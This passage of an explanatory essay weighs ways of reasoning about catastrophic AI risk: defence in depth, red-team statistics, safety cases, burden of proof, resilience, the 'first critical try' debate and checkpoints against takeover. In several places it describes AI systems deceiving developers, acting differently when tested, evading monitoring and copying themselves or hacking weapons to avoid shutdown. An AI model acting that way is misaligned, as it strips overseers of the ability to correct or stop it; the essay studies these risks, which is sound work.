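Invented numbers can show what the new reference points add. Suppose the baseline is 100, the orthogonal value is 0, the best possible outcome is 10,000 and the worst is −1,000. An AI that destroyed everything people value would score 0, which is only 9% of the way from the baseline to the worst case. It would fall 100% short of the best case, but an AI that doubled the world's value to 200 would also fall 98% short. Comparing outcomes with the baseline separates a disaster from a moderate success more clearly than comparing them with either extreme.

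Marklund and colleagues define performance as an average over everything the designer is unsure about. An AI with a 90% chance of scoring 200 and a 10% chance of scoring 0 has an average of 180, so it counts as beneficial. The definition therefore doesn't settle how much risk of ruin to accept. The baseline the AI is compared with may also be worse than the present, because a rival might deploy a dangerous AI even if a company holds back its own.

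Worst-case reasoning should include the AI's aims in its threat model. An AI seeking computing power may look for every way to get it, but it has no reason to choose the most harmful one.

### How engineers combine the two methods

Nuclear engineers protect a reactor with several layers, an approach called *defence in depth*. Careful design should prevent faults, and instruments should catch any that occur. Emergency cooling should keep a fault from melting the fuel, a strong building should contain the radioactive material if the fuel melts, and an evacuation plan should protect people if some of it escapes. Engineers plan each layer assuming the earlier ones have failed. They then use failure records for pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often all the layers would fail together. Navaie notes that nuclear regulators also require an explicit analysis of the uncertainty in such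 estimates.

The estimates are too low if engineers overlook something that can defeat several layers at once. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and then a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. A capable adversary could be even harder to account for, because it would look for a single way past every layer.

Finding the worst case helps only if people act on it properly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) says that at least two people had calculated how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode in the circumstances in which Chernobyl's later did. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive, so operators got instructions in their manuals to avoid those circumstances. But the control room didn't display the number they needed to do this, so they had to get it from a computer in another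 building.

Besides limiting catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours, aircraft regulators require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. This gives some protection if the probability estimate is wrong, but it depends on people recognizing which failures would be catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make software push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not classed this as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds, but two crashes followed, killing 346 people.

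Security engineers start with a threat model and often hire a *red team*, a group that attacks the system to find weaknesses its owners can repair. They can use statistics to interpret the results. If a red team makes 60 independent attempts and all of them fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on s. That limit applies only to attackers with similar skills, time and tools, so it is weak evidence about an AI that is much better at hacking than the red team.

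### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must identify the ways a disaster could happen and show what prevents each one. Test results and failure records can support individual claims, while worst-case reasoning helps find missing claims.

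An AI company could base its safety case on any term in the risk formula. It could argue that the model has no dangerous aims, which would lower q. It could argue that the model lacks the skills to do serious damage, or that monitoring would stop it even if it tried, either of which would lower s. But if the arguments about aims and monitoring both assume that the model's written reasoning is honest, a mistake in that assumption could defeat both.

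Safety cases can go badly wrong if their authors already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That record discouraged them from searching for the worst case, and they treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger.

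Navaie proposes stricter standards for AI safety research, under which researchers would treat each safety claim as if it were false and try to refute it. They would also require stronger evidence for claims that rule out more severe or less reversible harms. Navaie does not set a numerical target like the one in aviation, because AI has no comparable failure records or settled list of ways to fail, and AI systems keep changing. The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and a quantified account of the remaining uncertainty. It also has levels of disclosure, so that researchers can protect dangerous information and trade secrets.

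Navaie's pilot study of ten papers gives some idea of what would have to change. Nine discussed their limitations substantially, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. The eight papers that Navaie scored against the full code almost never included numerical estimates of the remaining risk. The samples are very small, but the papers seem to acknowledge uncertainty more often than they quantify it.

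Navaie says the code would make safety claims easier to check but would not certify any AI as safe. Rules for clinical trials make claims about medicines easier to check in the same way, without removing every risk. A company that adopted the code on its own would be at a disadvantage if its competitors kept publishing weaker evidence faster.

### Who has the burden of proof?

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but people disagree about whether AI developers should bear it. Some people who worry about AI complain that many machine learning researchers assume things will go well until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise. These researchers may not believe the risk is tiny, since some give a 10% chance of catastrophe in a survey and continue without changing their work.

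Part of the confusion is about what "conservative" means. In 2001 Yudkowsky pointed out that a conservative forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes light traffic, while a conservative engineer designs the bridge for heavy traffic.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. The comparison supports more research, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, since a 2% chance of an impact was worth taking seriously until astronomers knew more. AI may also be harder to study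 than an asteroid's path, because an AI may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan think a restriction needs a stronger justification if it is based on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. One of their historical warnings is the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

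Critics also want evidence from people who predict AI doom. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom, and object that it lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. The three have a personal interest in the question, since their critics say their work will destroy the world.

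Matching the evidence required to the cost of each decision would be better than giving one side the whole burden of proof. In the example of the company, safeguards that cost $10 billion are worthwhile once q reaches 1.25%, but refusing to release the system, which costs $100 billion, is better than safeguards only if q is above 45%. Cheap precautions therefore need much less evidence than a ban. By the same reasoning, a developer should need stronger evidence of safety for an irreversible step than for one it can reverse.

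### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They favour policies that would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to report accidents. They also want to promote competition and the release of models that anyone can download. They admit that these two measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

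Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is internet security. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down large shopping websites. In response, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same approach to biological weapons. For example, checking orders for synthetic DNA more carefully would help whether or not a terrorist used AI.

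By contrast, limiting who can have powerful AI relies on a single barrier, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. If the barrier fails, a society that has neglected its other defences will suffer more. They admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together.

*AI is not normal technology* objects to the reference class behind this view. Even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, AI may still be unlike past technologies. Resilience also depends on surviving the first failures. Companies could repair their software after a worm because the worm had not destroyed the companies. Nobody could recover from extinction, though the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might prevent some paths to it.

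### A single critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people cannot learn to control superintelligent AI by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had called the attempt that must succeed the "first critical try". He thinks people could solve the problem in a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts. He accepts that experiments on weaker AI can teach developers a great deal, but doubts that they can teach enough, partly because some problems may appear only in more capable systems. If AI becomes able to deceive its developers after about half of the problems have appeared, the rest will first appear in systems that may already be hiding something. *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes their argument by comparing the task to that of a high school student who has one chance to secure a computer against the US National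 Security Agency.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky draws on the history of space probes, which engineers can't physically reach after launch. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio so that engineers could fix problems on Mars. In November 1982, a battery update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. In 1993, NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was vapour that had leaked into the fuel lines during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

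These cases show that a method for correcting mistakes can itself fail and that tests can miss conditions that matter. But Viking 1 landed successfully on NASA's first attempt at Mars and worked for six years before the mistake. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) gives the moon landing as another difficult task that people got right the first time, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith adds that developers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, including failed attempts by an AI to take over.

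The two sides therefore agree that there could be a failure nobody survives, and that people can learn from earlier failures. They disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker AI will still apply to stronger AI. Past generations of models provide some evidence about this. If researchers kept correctly predicting from one model how the next would misbehave, that would be a reason to trust their method more. But it wouldn't show that the method works for an AI that can defeat its makers, since none of the earlier models could.

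One reader of *Irretrievability* asks whether an AI that tries to take over would also have only one chance. If people noticed a failed attempt, they could shut the AI down and prepare for the next one. Another reader doubts that a failed attempt would lead to lasting protection. Humanity would also have to survive more than one critical try, because companies would keep building new systems. If 100 systems each carried an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them all. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved with each new system, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

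Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that mildly different stories about an AI takeover lead to substantially different plans for research and policy. Someone who expects a single, sudden critical try will want to postpone it until the theory is much better, while someone who expects a series of smaller tests will want to make sure people learn from each.

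### Checkpoints

Some optimists argue that people will have many opportunities to prevent a disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out their reasoning:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI, letting it control the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to dangerous weapons, and failing to switch it off.
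3. People can intervene at every checkpoint.
4. So people can prevent the disaster.

Pinker says the solution to a malevolent and all-powerful computer is not to build one. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument about how companies adopt AI. They say a company would shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly, long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

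Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligent AI could earn money, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This objection is serious if the AI is far more capable than people at almost everything, but weaker if it is only slightly ahead, has few resources and can't yet make reliable copies of itself.

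They consider the decision to build the AI a more promising checkpoint, but it would work only if people recognized the danger and agreed to stop. New models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not predict. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it. Governments have since shown that they can act quickly, as when the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But OpenAI's pause in some of its tests in early July did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

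As with the layers of protection in a nuclear reactor, multiplying the probabilities for each checkpoint requires caution. If each of five checkpoints independently had a 50% chance of stopping a disaster, only one potential disaster in 32, or about 3%, would get past them all. But if there is also a 30% chance that people never recognize the danger, in which case every checkpoint fails, the chance of disaster rises to about 32%. Adding more checkpoints could not bring it below 30%, but better ways of recognizing dangerous AI could.

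People also can't learn from failures or act on them at the next checkpoint unless they hear about them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the European Union's duty to report serious AI incidents has important limits, and that similar events could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. The attack on Hugging Face had already ended by the time OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach.
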